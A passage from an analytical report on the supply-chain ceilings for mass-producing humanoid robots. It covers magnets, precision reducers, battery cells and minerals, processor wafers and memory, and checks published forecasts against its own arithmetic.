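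The supply of heat-resistant magnets may be tighter than the total suggests. Magnets weaken as they get hot, so makers add dysprosium or terbium, two heavy rare earths that come mainly from China and Myanmar. The IEA reports that these elements make up 8.5 to 11% of the magnets in high-performance car motors. If robots needed the same grade, 100 million of them would take 25,000 to 33,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths a year. They might need much less, because some producers have already cut their use by more than half, adding the heavy elements only around the edges of the magnet's grains.

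### Motors with fewer rare earths

Ferrite magnets, a cheap ceramic kind used in loudspeakers and household appliances, contain no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit of volume as rare-earth magnets. Matching the reference robot's 3 kg of magnets would therefore take about ten times the volume of ferrite. Because ferrite is about a third less dense, those magnets would weigh roughly 20 kg. The motors would also have to be larger, so the robot would use much of its strength to move its own weight.

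Iron nitride could avoid that extra weight. In theory it is nearly as strong as NdFeB, and iron and nitrogen are both abundant. But the IEA places it between the laboratory and pilot stages, with doubts about whether it can withstand heat and be made in bulk. One American company has begun building a factory to make it.

An induction motor needs no permanent magnets. It creates its magnetic field with electric current, which takes more copper and wastes some energy as heat. If this doubled the copper in a robot's windings from 4 to 8 kg, copper demand at the reference output would rise by 400,000 tonnes a year, or 1.4% of refined copper production. That is much easier to find than 300,000 tonnes of magnets. The extra energy use is a more serious problem, because the robot runs on a battery. The IEA reports that permanent-magnet motors use 20 to 40% less energy than ordinary motors, so a robot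 without them could need 25 to 67% more energy for the same movements.

A partial switch away from rare-earth magnets seems more likely than a complete one. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers redesigned motors and other products, and Japan's total rare-earth demand is still nearly 30% below its 2010 level. If robots used 30% less magnet material, they would need 210,000 tonnes of magnets instead of 300,000, which is still at least two-thirds of current output.

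### Ceilings for gears, screws and sensors

Electric motors work best when they spin fast, but a robot's joints have to turn slowly and push hard. A reducer is a precision gearbox that makes this exchange. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor and gets nearly 100 times the torque. Humanoids use several kinds:

- A planetary reducer has a central gear that drives several smaller gears around the inside of a toothed ring. It suits joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs.
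- A cycloidal reducer has a disc that rolls off-centre inside a ring of pins. It is common in elbows.
- A strain wave gear has a thin, flexible steel cup inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. An oval part called the wave generator presses the cup against the ring as it spins. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the oval moves the cup by only two teeth, which gives a ratio of 100 to 1 in a very small space, such as a wrist.

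Some joints push in a straight line instead. In these joints, the motor turns a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by small threaded rollers, which moves a rod in and out.

Denain and Rivière calculated the component ceiling for each of these parts and several others. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and their example humanoid needs 6, so the ceiling is 500,000 robots a year. Building 100 million robots would take 600 million reducers, 200 times the present annual output. The table repeats the calculation for the other parts.

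| Part | Ceiling at present output (robots a year) | Expansion needed for 100 million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 200 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 200 times |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 100 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 80 times |
| High-resolution encoders (joint-angle sensors) | 1,250,000 | 80 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 67 times |
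| Ball screws and lead screws | 2,500,000 each | 40 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 27 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 22 times |

A robot needs all of its parts, so the part whose supply can equip the fewest robots limits production. That limit is 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025 but only 0.5% of the reference output. Robot makers could secure enough copper by outbidding other buyers, but this would hardly help with precision parts. Even if they got every planetary reducer in the world, they would have less than 1% of what they needed.

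Parts that phones, cars and computers also use are in far better supply. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and Denain and Rivière calculate that a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them, so a hundred million would use less than 10%. The supply of bearings is tighter than it looks, because a robot might contain a hundred of them, counting the small ones. The reference output would then need 10 billion bearings a year, and the industry makes tens of billions.

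### How far to trust the ceilings

Industrial robot arms already take a fifth or more of the supply of reducers. Manufacturers build about 570,000 arms a year, and with six or seven joints each, those arms use around 3.4 to 4 million of the roughly 17 million reducers that Denain and Rivière count across the three types.

The ceilings are also based on a fairly simple robot. The figures imply 12 strain wave gears per humanoid. Adding the 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal gears gives 22 reducers, near the low end of the 20 to 40 that Denain and Rivière say is typical. If each robot had 36 motors, the average that Adamas Intelligence found, with a reducer on each and the same mix of gears, the ceilings would be around 40% lower.

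Denain and Rivière regard their production estimates for screws, sensors and servo motors as likely lower bounds, because few manufacturers publish figures. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robots and their components, because robots have no standard parts list and the supply data are poor.

The size of the existing gear industry also depends on which gears are counted. Cheap planetary gears turn the chucks of cordless drills, and conventional automatic car gearboxes contain several sets, so the world probably makes well over a hundred million sets a year. These gears are too loose or too heavy for a robot's hip, but their makers already have much of the necessary machinery and skill. The same is true of motor makers. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* rates motors as a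 low supply risk because factories already make them in volume for cars, industry and electronics.

McKinsey considers strain wave gears and roller screws the worst bottlenecks and thinks production of cycloidal reducers is easier to expand, even though Denain and Rivière give cycloidal reducers a lower ceiling. That ceiling depends on how many parts factories make now, while McKinsey also considers how hard it is to add capacity. Strain wave gears and roller screws need specialised machinery, tight tolerances and long testing with each customer, and few companies make them. The difficulty of adding capacity is the better guide for an output 100 or 200 times larger than today's.

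The 16,000 humanoids of 2025 used about 350,000 reducers, at 22 each. That was only 2% of world output, and no supplier would build a huge factory for it. McKinsey describes a standoff in which suppliers wait for large orders before they invest, while robot makers can't win large orders until parts get cheaper. Firm orders for millions of robots would end this standoff.

### How far gear output could grow

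Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030, in line with manufacturers' existing expansion plans. That would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If a sudden leap in what robots can do created enormous demand, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Even then, output would need to grow another 7 to 20 times to supply 100 million a year.

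The higher range is a judgement rather than a forecast based on factory plans. The main reason for it is that reducers, though hard to make, are ordinary metal parts. Their tolerances are in micrometres, compared with nanometres for chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers have also started to expand aggressively and accept lower profits, as they did with solar panels and batteries.

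The machines that make these parts could slow robot production. Humanoid.guide reports that one precision grinding machine produces only 6 to 8 wave generators a day, and that lead times have reached 14 months. Building 100 million robots a year with twelve strain wave gears each would require 1.2 billion gears a year. Making their wave generators would take about 490,000 grinding machines, each producing seven a day and running almost every day. Humanoid.guide also expects the grinding of screw threads to limit output until 2027 or 2028.

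Forming, which presses metal into shape instead of cutting it away, might be fast enough to make half a million grinding machines unnecessary. Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production* reports that the German supplier Schaeffler has finished extensive tests of formed strain wave gears for humanoids and plans to make them at scale from 2027. According to The Robot Report, the company has already supplied more than 2 million formed strain wave gears over ten years. That averages about 200,000 a year, enough for some 17,000 robots, so the method is proven but production is still far below the necessary scale.

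Production of force and torque sensors may be harder to speed up. Makers have to calibrate each six-axis sensor precisely, and McKinsey reports that little of this work is automated. The car industry is little help because it has few uses for such sensors.

### Designs with more or fewer precision parts

Hands affect a robot's parts count the most. McKinsey reports that Tesla's Optimus has 78 actuators, 28 in its body and 50 in its hands. Denain and Rivière give about 50 per hand, but they probably mean 50 for the pair. They expect hands this complex to triple a robot's need for reducers or a little more, and 78 is about three and a half times 22. Finger gears are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing factories may not be able to make them.

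Many jobs don't need such hands. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing rarely require full dexterity, and that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A robot that needs fingers can have the finger motors in its forearm, where they pull the joints with cables, like tendons. The forearm has more room than the hand, so the motors and gears can be larger and easier to make.

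Lower gear ratios in the legs can also reduce the demand for precision gears. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) describes leg joints with ratios of only 5 or 10 to 1, compared with 50 to 160 to 1 in the arms. A low ratio needs only a simple planetary gear. The joint also moves freely when something pushes it, so the robot can estimate forces from the motor's current and may not need a torque sensor there. But the motor has to supply more torque. To produce 100 newton-metres at the joint, it has to supply about 10 newton-metres with a 10 to 1 reducer, compared with about 1 with a 100 to 1 reducer. The larger motor needs more magnets and copper, so this design eases the shortage of gears but worsens the shortage of magnets.

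Roller screws can replace reducers in knees and ankles, where the load is heavy and the movement short. According to *The Humanoid Actuation Report*, these joints need extra sensors, and fewer torque sensors than roller screws can be made. Designers can still mix screw and reducer joints according to which parts are available.

A wheeled base removes most of the leg joints, but the robot can no longer climb stairs or cross rough ground. If this cut the number of planetary reducers from six to two, the supply of those reducers would be enough for 1.5 million robots a year, three times as many as before, and their production would need to grow 67-fold instead of 200-fold. But the robot would still have four cycloidal reducers, and their supply would limit output to 500,000 robots a year until designers replaced some of those too.

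## Battery cells

Batteries are much easier to supply than gears. The world already makes enough lithium-ion cells each year for more than 600 million reference robots, but only enough planetary reducers for 500,000. The number of batteries each robot will need is less certain, because a robot that works around the clock could wear one out every year.

A battery pack is a set of cells in a casing with control electronics. At 2.5 kWh per pack, building 100 million robots a year would take 250 GWh of cells annually. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global lithium ion battery demand rose 29% in 2025* puts world demand in 2025 at 1,590 GWh, so the robots would need the equivalent of 16% of that. Demand grew by about 360 GWh that year, which is more than the robots would need. Denain and Rivière put world output at 2,000 GWh and conclude that batteries would not hold back robot production.

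A robot needs about as much magnet material as an electric car, but a small fraction of the battery capacity. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) gives an average battery size of just under 60 kWh for battery-electric cars in China, nearly 70 kWh in the European Union and 90 kWh in the United States. One car therefore takes as many cells as 24 to 36 robots. The cells for 100 million robots would equip a little over 4 million Chinese battery-electric cars. Carmakers built nearly 22 million electric cars of all kinds in 2025, according to the IEA.

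### Spare capacity and the right kind of cell

At the end of 2025, the world's cell factories had a nameplate capacity of more than 4,000 GWh a year. Subtracting 2025 demand leaves about 2,400 GWh, nearly ten times what 100 million robots need. Much of that capacity isn't ready to use, because some factories opened during the year and most take more than five years to approach their rated output, according to the IEA. But an eighth of the apparent surplus would be enough for the reference output. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Battery demand to reach 1.6 TWh in 2025* (2025) forecasts that the oversupply will last into the next decade, with 84% of supply in China.

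Not all of these factories make the cells that robot makers prefer. The positive electrode contains mostly nickel in one of the two main types of cell and iron phosphate in the other. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Near Commercialization as Solid-State Batteries Advance* (2026) reports that most humanoids use nickel-rich cells because they store more energy for their weight. LG Energy Solution's *Humanoid Robots Are Changing Everyday Life* (2026) also recommends nickel-rich cells, but the company sells them to six robot makers.

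Iron-phosphate cells made up over 55% of the batteries in electric vehicles in 2025, according to the IEA. The other types came to at most 540 GWh, and supplying 100 million robots with nickel-rich cells would take almost half that amount. Some of the capacity to make these cells lacks buyers because Korean manufacturers built American factories for carmakers that have since cut their plans. Companies in the United States have switched more than 50 GWh of capacity to iron phosphate, mostly for electricity storage.

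Robots could also use iron-phosphate cells. The latest ones store up to 205 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 265 for nickel-rich cells, so the cells in a 2.5 kWh pack would weigh about 12 kg instead of 9.4 kg. The extra volume may be harder to accommodate than the extra weight. Still, a shortage of nickel-rich cells would probably make robots slightly heavier or shorten their run times rather than reduce the number built.

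### How quickly packs wear out

How long a pack lasts depends on how much power the robot draws, and the published figures differ by a factor of four. Todd gives 0.3 kW for Tesla's Optimus. Adamas Intelligence gives 0.5 kW during intensive activity, but expects the robot's 2.3 kWh pack to last about eight hours of mixed work, which implies an average of 0.29 kW. A run time of around two hours in motion, which TrendForce also gives for this pack, implies 1.15 kW.

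Cycle life is the number of full charges and discharges a battery can take before it loses too much capacity, often 20% of the original. The examples here assume 1,500 cycles for nickel-rich cells and 4,000 for iron phosphate. Neither figure comes from measurements of robots, and heavy loads or very fast charging could shorten the cycle life of both types.

Suppose a warehouse robot draws 0.5 kW and works 20 hours a day. A 2.5 kWh pack runs it for five hours, so the robot needs four charges a day, or 1,460 a year. A nickel-rich pack would wear out in about a year, so the robot would use about seven packs over the seven-year life that Nikolic assumes.

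| Work and cell type | Power | Hours a day | Charges a day | Pack lasts | Packs used in seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light housework, nickel-rich | 0.3 kW | 8 | about 1 | 4.3 years | 1.6 |
| Warehouse, nickel-rich | 0.5 kW | 20 | 4 | 1 year | 6.8 |
| Warehouse, iron phosphate | 0.5 kW | 20 | 4 | 2.7 years | 2.6 |
| Constant heavy movement, nickel-rich | 1.15 kW | 20 | 9 | 5 months | 16 |

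Replacing worn packs could therefore take more cells than building the robots. If all 300 million robots in the reference fleet did the warehouse job with nickel-rich cells, they would wear out 730 GWh of cells a year, equal to 46% of world demand in 2025. The same job with iron phosphate cells would wear out about 270 GWh a year, and light housework with nickel-rich cells would wear out about 175 GWh.

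The price of cells is unlikely to discourage such heavy use. SNE Research's *Technology Development Status and Market Outlook for Humanoid Robots and Robot Batteries* (2026) forecasts that cells for humanoids will cost $94 per kilowatt-hour by 2035. The cells in a replacement pack would then cost $235, a small yearly expense for a $20,000 robot that works 20 hours a day.

### Spare packs, larger packs and cords

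A robot that works around the clock can't spend hours plugged in, so some designs let the owner swap the battery pack. Agility Robotics' Digit and Apptronik's Apollo can change packs without restarting, according to TrendForce. The number of spares needed depends on how long a pack takes to charge relative to how long it lasts. If a pack lasts five hours and charges in one, five robots can share a spare, and 100 million robots need 20 million spares, or 50 GWh. If charging takes as long as the pack lasts, every robot needs its own spare, and the initial requirement doubles from 250 GWh to 500 GWh, or 31% of 2025 demand. SNE Research expects swapping to be most common in factories and warehouses, while robots in shops and homes recharge at docks.

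With spare packs, owners have to buy more cells at the start, but the cells don't wear out faster. Two packs used in turn each last about twice as long as one used alone, so the warehouse robot still uses roughly seven packs over its life.

Argus Media expects a typical humanoid to carry 2 to 5 kWh. With 5 kWh packs, 100 million robots would initially need 500 GWh of cells, but the warehouse robot would charge twice a day instead of four times, so its pack would last two years. For heavily used robots, lifetime demand for cells depends mainly on energy use and cycle life. Pack size matters more for lightly used robots, because their packs may wear out from age or outlast the robot before reaching their cycle limit.

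Some robots may not need a large battery. Adamas Intelligence suggests powering robots through a cord where they repeat the same task in an uncluttered space. If a fifth of the reference output were powered this way, the initial battery requirement would fall from 250 to 200 GWh. The need for replacement batteries could fall by more, because robots at fixed stations are likely to be among the most heavily used.

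Solid-state cells, which replace the usual liquid between the electrodes with a solid, could increase run times and reduce the need for spares. TrendForce expects humanoids to need more than 74 GWh of them in 2035. Asia Business Daily's *Humanoid Robots to Reach 53 Million Units by 2040* (2026) reports an SNE Research forecast of only 5.65 GWh for that year. Fully solid cells are still prototypes, so the reference output can't depend on them yet.

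### The forecast of 138 GWh in 2040

The 138.3 GWh of humanoid batteries in SNE Research's February 2026 forecast for 2040 is the capacity of all the packs in the fleet, including those sold in earlier years, not annual demand. The firm expects 53.3 million humanoids to be in operation that year, with an average battery of 2.59 kWh, and multiplying the two gives 138 GWh. The totals for 2025, 2030 and 2035 also equal the fleet times the average pack. Asia Business Daily reports the 2040 figure as battery "demand", while LG Energy Solution describes it more accurately as installed capacity.

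Annual battery purchases for new robots would be much lower than 138 GWh. SNE Research expects the fleet to grow from 6.79 million in 2035 to 53.3 million in 2040, or about 51% a year. At that steady rate, it would grow by around 18 million robots in 2040, whose packs would hold 47 GWh. Purchases would reach 138 GWh only if owners also replaced every pack in the previous year's fleet. A company representative said that robot packs would probably need replacing sooner than car packs and that actual demand could far exceed the forecast.

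The firm may have made the same mistake in its revenue forecast. It expects the market for humanoid cells to be worth $10.5 billion in 2040, when cells cost around $70 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, 138 GWh would cost $9.7 billion, so the forecast seems to count the whole fleet's cells as one year's sales.

### Lithium, nickel, cobalt and graphite

Both main cell types contain lithium, and their negative electrodes are mostly graphite. Nickel-rich cells also contain nickel and usually a little cobalt. The table uses typical material contents for each type, with nickel, cobalt and manganese in an 8:1:1 ratio in the nickel-rich cell. World output figures come from the US Geological Survey's yearly summaries: *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026), *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026) and *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026).

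| Mineral | Per kWh, nickel-rich | Per kWh, iron phosphate | World mine output in 2025 | Share for 250 GWh, nickel-rich | Share for 250 GWh, iron phosphate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 0.10 kg | 0.09 kg | 290,000 tonnes | 9% | 8% |
| Nickel | 0.64 kg | none | 3.9 million tonnes | 4% | none |
| Cobalt | 0.08 kg | none | 310,000 tonnes | 6% | none |
| Graphite | 0.9 kg | 1.0 kg | 1.8 million tonnes (natural only) | 13% | 14% |

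Lithium's true share is probably higher than the table shows, because the table counts only the lithium in finished cells. Jaskula estimates that the world consumed 263,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, 88% of it in batteries. Dividing the battery portion by 1,590 GWh gives about 0.15 kg per kilowatt-hour, including processing losses and any additions to buyers' stocks. At that rate, 100 million robots would need 37,500 tonnes, or 13% of mine output.

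Lithium mines could supply that much fairly soon. Their output grew by 68,000 tonnes in 2025 and exceeded consumption by 27,000 tonnes. The surplus may not last, since the IEA reports that lithium prices more than doubled in the year to early 2026, partly because of growing demand for electricity storage. Robot makers could afford to pay more, though. At the average US contract price in 2025, the lithium for one reference robot would cost about $18, compared with over $400 for a 60 kWh car.

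Nickel is plentiful too. Stewart reports a market surplus of 189,000 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025, more than the 160,000 tonnes that 100 million nickel-rich packs would contain. The share for graphite overstates the difficulty because it counts only mined graphite, and battery makers also use synthetic graphite.

Ewing reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 73% of the world's cobalt in 2025 and has capped exports at 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of what it mined in 2025. 100 million nickel-rich packs would contain 20,000 tonnes of cobalt, about a fifth of one year's quota. Robot makers that couldn't get enough cobalt could switch to iron phosphate cells, which contain none.

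Morgan Stanley's estimates per robot are close to these contents for nickel and cobalt, but higher for graphite and lithium. The bank's list, which Market Index reproduces, includes 1.4 kg of nickel and 180 g of cobalt, about what a 2.2 kWh nickel-rich pack contains. Such a pack would hold about 2 kg of graphite, but the list gives 3 kg. If the list's 2 kg of lithium is carbonate, it contains 0.38 kg of the metal, close to the 0.33 kg that such a pack needs, including losses. The bank's market forecast also suggests that the lithium figure is for carbonate. According to InvestMETS's *Robots join critical minerals queue*, the bank estimates that humanoids could add about 20% to lithium demand and 10% to nickel demand, relative to 2030 levels. If each robot needed 2 kg of lithium metal, the percentage increase for lithium would be about 19 times that for nickel, based on today's mine output,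 rather than twice as in the forecast.

Nikolic's total of 1.6 million tonnes of battery metals for 400 million robots is 4 kg per robot. That is about twice the lithium, nickel and cobalt in the reference robot's pack, even if the pack uses nickel-rich cells. The difference may arise for the same reason, or because Nikolic assumes a larger battery.

### Two claims about lithium

Building a billion reference robots a year would take 250,000 tonnes of lithium for their batteries, or 375,000 tonnes with losses, which is between 0.9 and 1.3 times mine output in 2025. Someone in the online discussion of Todd's essay suggested that it would take ten times the world's lithium production at the time, which is too high for this battery. Ten times the output of 2024, the year before the discussion, would provide 2.2 kg per robot, enough for a pack of 15 to 22 kWh whose cells alone would weigh 56 to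 84 kg.

The suggestion probably comes from confusing a yearly build of one billion robots with a fleet of ten billion. Adamas Intelligence had calculated that a fleet of ten billion would take 14 times annual lithium output, and in 2026 its managing director told S&P Global that such a fleet would take "more than 10 times". The suggestion may instead come from a units mistake, because treating 2 kg of lithium carbonate per robot as pure lithium would also give about nine times the output of 2024. It came without a calculation, so it's hard to be sure.

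Adamas Intelligence's own figure is reasonable. Fourteen times the 2024 output of 222,000 tonnes is 3.1 million tonnes, or 0.31 kg per robot. For the 2.3 kWh pack the firm describes, that is 0.135 kg per kilowatt-hour, which is between the content of a finished cell and the amount that includes losses. The same 3.1 million tonnes is 10.7 times 2025 output, so growth in mining alone could explain why the multiple fell from 14 to "more than 10".

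The firm's other multiples also fit a nickel-rich pack of this size:

| Mineral | Multiple of annual output for ten billion robots | Implied amount per robot, using 2024 output | Content of a 2.3 kWh nickel-rich pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 14 | 0.31 kg | 0.23 kg (0.35 kg with losses) |
| Graphite | 13 | 2.0 kg | 2.1 kg |
| Cobalt | 8 | 0.24 kg | 0.18 kg |
| Nickel | 4 | 1.5 kg | 1.5 kg |

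These totals assume one pack per robot, and Adamas Intelligence notes that spare packs would multiply them. But 3.1 million tonnes of lithium is only 8% of the 37 million tonnes that Jaskula gives for world reserves. The first set of packs for the reference fleet of 300 million robots would use three to five months of current lithium output.

Making a billion robots a year would require lithium output to roughly double if other buyers kept using as much as they do now. Output grew by 31% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in under three years. But that growth came after very high prices from 2021 to early 2023 encouraged mining companies to invest, so it may be hard to repeat unless prices rise again.

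Recycling could supply much of the lithium for replacement packs. The IEA expects growth in electric-car batteries to bring a similar volume of old ones to recyclers about 15 years later, but the warehouse robots' packs would wear out after one to three years. Recyclers already have more capacity than material to process.

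## Processors and memory

Building 100 million robots a year would take about a quarter of the world's most advanced processor wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) and between a quarter and a third of its computer memory. It would also take 16% of the world's battery cells, but battery makers have idle factories. The factories that make advanced chips are full, largely because of demand from companies building AI data centres, which can outbid almost anyone.

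### The chips in a robot

A humanoid contains four main groups of chips:

- One or two large processors run the AI model that turns camera images into movements. The reference robot has one, with an area of 400 mm².
- Memory chips hold the model and its data while it runs. The kind in robots, LPDDR, is a form of DRAM.
- Image sensors sit behind the camera lenses.
- Dozens of small chips control the motors and manage the power supply.

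Image sensors are easy to supply, since 100 million robots would use less than 10% of the cameras the world makes. The small chips come from older production lines, many of which use wafers 200 mm across. Nobody seems to have published the total area of these chips in a humanoid, so this is a rough estimate. Forty microcontrollers of 15 mm² each take up 600 mm². Each of the 36 motors also needs a driver chip and about six power transistors to switch the current in its coils. At 40 mm² per motor, these add 1,440 mm², for a total of about 2,000 mm² per robot. If each 200 mm wafer yields 25,000 mm² of working chips, one wafer is enough for 12 or 13 robots, and 100 million robots a year would need about 8 million wafers.

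SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) puts the capacity of these lines at 7.9 million wafers a month. The robots would therefore use about one month's output, or 8% of a year's. Manufacturers can also make such chips on older 300 mm lines. An 8% share is manageable with a few years' notice, but a shortage of cheap chips can still stop a factory. In 2021, carmakers parked otherwise finished cars because they lacked microcontrollers that cost a few dollars each.

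### From one die to a million wafers

Advanced processors come from 300 mm wafers. The manufacturer prints many copies of a chip on each wafer and cuts them apart into dies. The number of working 400 mm² dies per wafer follows in three steps:

1. The wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing by 400 mm² gives 177 dies.
2. The outer 3 mm is unusable, and rectangular dies don't fit neatly inside a circle. That leaves about 137 whole dies.
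3. Some dies have defects. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives typical yields of 50 to 85% for advanced chips, which leaves 69 to 116 working dies.

A round figure of 100 dies per wafer is therefore reasonable. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same ratio, with about ten thousand wafers for a million robot processors of this size. At this ratio, building 100 million robots a year with one processor each takes a million wafers a year.

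Some robots may have two processors. According to the news site Parameter, Morgan Stanley estimates that Tesla would need 20 million processors to build 10 million Optimus robots, and over 200 million for 100 million robots. If those chips were also 400 mm², the reference output would need two million wafers.

### Comparison with phones and AI chips

Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller transistors. The main processor in the Jetson Thor, the current generation of Nvidia's robot computers, is made with TSMC's N4 process, which belongs to the 5 nm family. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC and other manufacturers produced 3.8 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm in 2025. It divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated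 price per wafer, then scaled up the result to include the other manufacturers.

| Production or use | Wafers a year | One million robot wafers as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, 2025 | 3.8 million | 26% |
| 5 nm family only, 2025 | 2.4 million | 42% |
| 3 nm family only, 2025 | 1.4 million | 70% |
| AI chips from the four largest US designers, 2025 | about 0.4 million | 250% |
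| 3 nm wafers for smartphones, 2026 | 0.44 million | 230% |

With two processors per robot, all these shares double.

The figure for AI chips follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. Robots at the reference output would need two and a half times as many wafers as those companies used. Smartphones use more wafers than the last row suggests, because many phone processors are made on other processes. If the world sells 1.2 billion phones a year with processors of about 100 mm², the phones need a little over 2 million wafers, about twice as many as the robots. The phone processors have three times the total area of the robots' processors, but smaller dies waste less silicon at the wafer's edge and lose less to each defect.

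SEMI (2025) reports a much higher capacity for advanced chips, 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026, or about 14 million a year. That count includes 7 nm lines and measures what factories could make, while Epoch AI estimates what they sold. The robots' million wafers would be 7% of SEMI's total. Robot makers could use the older lines. Nvidia's previous robot computer, the Jetson Orin, used a Samsung 8 nm process, so it didn't compete with the newest AI chips for manufacturing capacity. Going back to an older process would reduce performance, since the Thor has up to 7.5 times the Orin's AI computing power and 3.5 times its energy efficiency, according to *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025).

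Chiam and colleagues expect the successor to Thor, Nvidia's robot computer, to use a 3 nm process, the same process as Nvidia's next data-centre processors, and the generation after that to use 2 nm. Nvidia earns a higher profit margin on data-centre processors than on robot computers, so it has little reason to give robots priority while wafers are scarce.

That competition is getting worse. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't expand quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, and building more takes about two years.

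Over a longer period, a million wafers a year looks achievable. SEMI expects advanced monthly capacity to grow by 240,000 wafers between 2026 and 2028, which is nearly 3 million wafers a year, and robots would need about a third of that growth. Robot makers could also afford higher processor prices. A 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500 by Epoch AI's estimate, or $175 per working processor. Doubling that price would add less than 1% to the cost of a $20,000 robot.

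### Memory for 100 million robots

If each robot has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, as much as 16 phones with 8 GB each, the reference output needs 12.8 exabytes (12.8 billion GB) a year.

TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) puts world memory supply in 2026 at 40 exabytes, a figure from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. A second estimate for 2026 can be derived from Chiam, Xie and Wang, who calculate that halving sales of consumer devices would free 55,390 million gigabits of memory, or 14% of demand. At eight bits to a byte, total demand is about 49 exabytes.

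| Memory per robot | Needed for 100 million robots | Share if supply is 40 exabytes | Share if supply is 49 exabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB | 12.8 exabytes | 32% | 26% |
| 64 GB | 6.4 exabytes | 16% | 13% |
| 32 GB | 3.2 exabytes | 8% | 7% |

If 100 million robots had 128 GB of memory each, they would need about 13 exabytes, nearly as much as all the phones, PCs and other consumer electronics that people buy in a year. The SemiAnalysis figure implies that those devices use almost 14 exabytes. Phones alone contain roughly 10 exabytes, assuming 1.2 billion phones with 8 GB each.

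A robot may not need 128 GB of memory. Most of the leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. At one byte per parameter, even the largest of these needs only 14 GB and would fit in a 32 GB module with room for camera data. Nvidia already lists a cheaper Thor module with 64 GB. But the memory in Nvidia's top module has doubled each generation, from 32 GB in Xavier to 64 GB in Orin and 128 GB in Thor, and Chiam and colleagues expect later modules to have more. If robot models grow as language models did, 128 GB could soon be too little.

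### What AI data centres leave for robots

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising towards four, so each gigabyte of HBM leaves three or four fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for other buyers. According to TrendForce, AI will use only about 3 exabytes of high-speed memory in 2026, but making it will take nearly 20% of the world's DRAM capacity.

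Memory prices have risen sharply as a result. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $155 billion, with manufacturers' inventories at historic lows and most new capacity going to servers. Dividing that revenue by a quarter of the year's estimated supply gives an average price of roughly $12 to $16 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory in a reference robot would cost $1,600 to $2,000, or 8 to 10% of the machine's price. Robot makers might pay somewhat less, because the average includes expensive HBM.

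Robot makers can't outbid other users for memory as easily as they could for copper. If memory prices doubled again, a robot with 128 GB would cost well over $1,000 more to build. Manufacturers would probably fit 32 or 64 GB instead.

Lower sales of consumer devices wouldn't free enough memory. Even if sales of phones, PCs and other such devices fell by half, the memory saved would equip only 54 million robots with 128 GB each. Chiam, Xie and Wang think a fall of 10 to 15% is more likely, and a 10% fall would free enough for 11 million robots.

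Supply also grows slowly. TrendForce says DRAM capacity grows 10 to 15% a year, or 4 to 6 exabytes on a base of 40. Robots would need all of that growth for two to three years to reach 12.8 exabytes. If robot production instead rose evenly over ten years, and DRAM capacity kept growing at the present rate, robots would take between a fifth and a third of each year's growth.

*Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) explains why faster growth is difficult. A DRAM cell stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a tall, narrow capacitor. The capacitors are now so small that sensors can barely distinguish the charge from noise, so DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, whereas it grew about a hundredfold per decade at the industry's peak. Manufacturers can still make more memory in existing factories by installing newer processes. Once its defect rate comes down, Samsung's latest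 process will yield about 70% more memory per wafer than its 1a process. To increase production further, manufacturers have to build new factories, which takes years.

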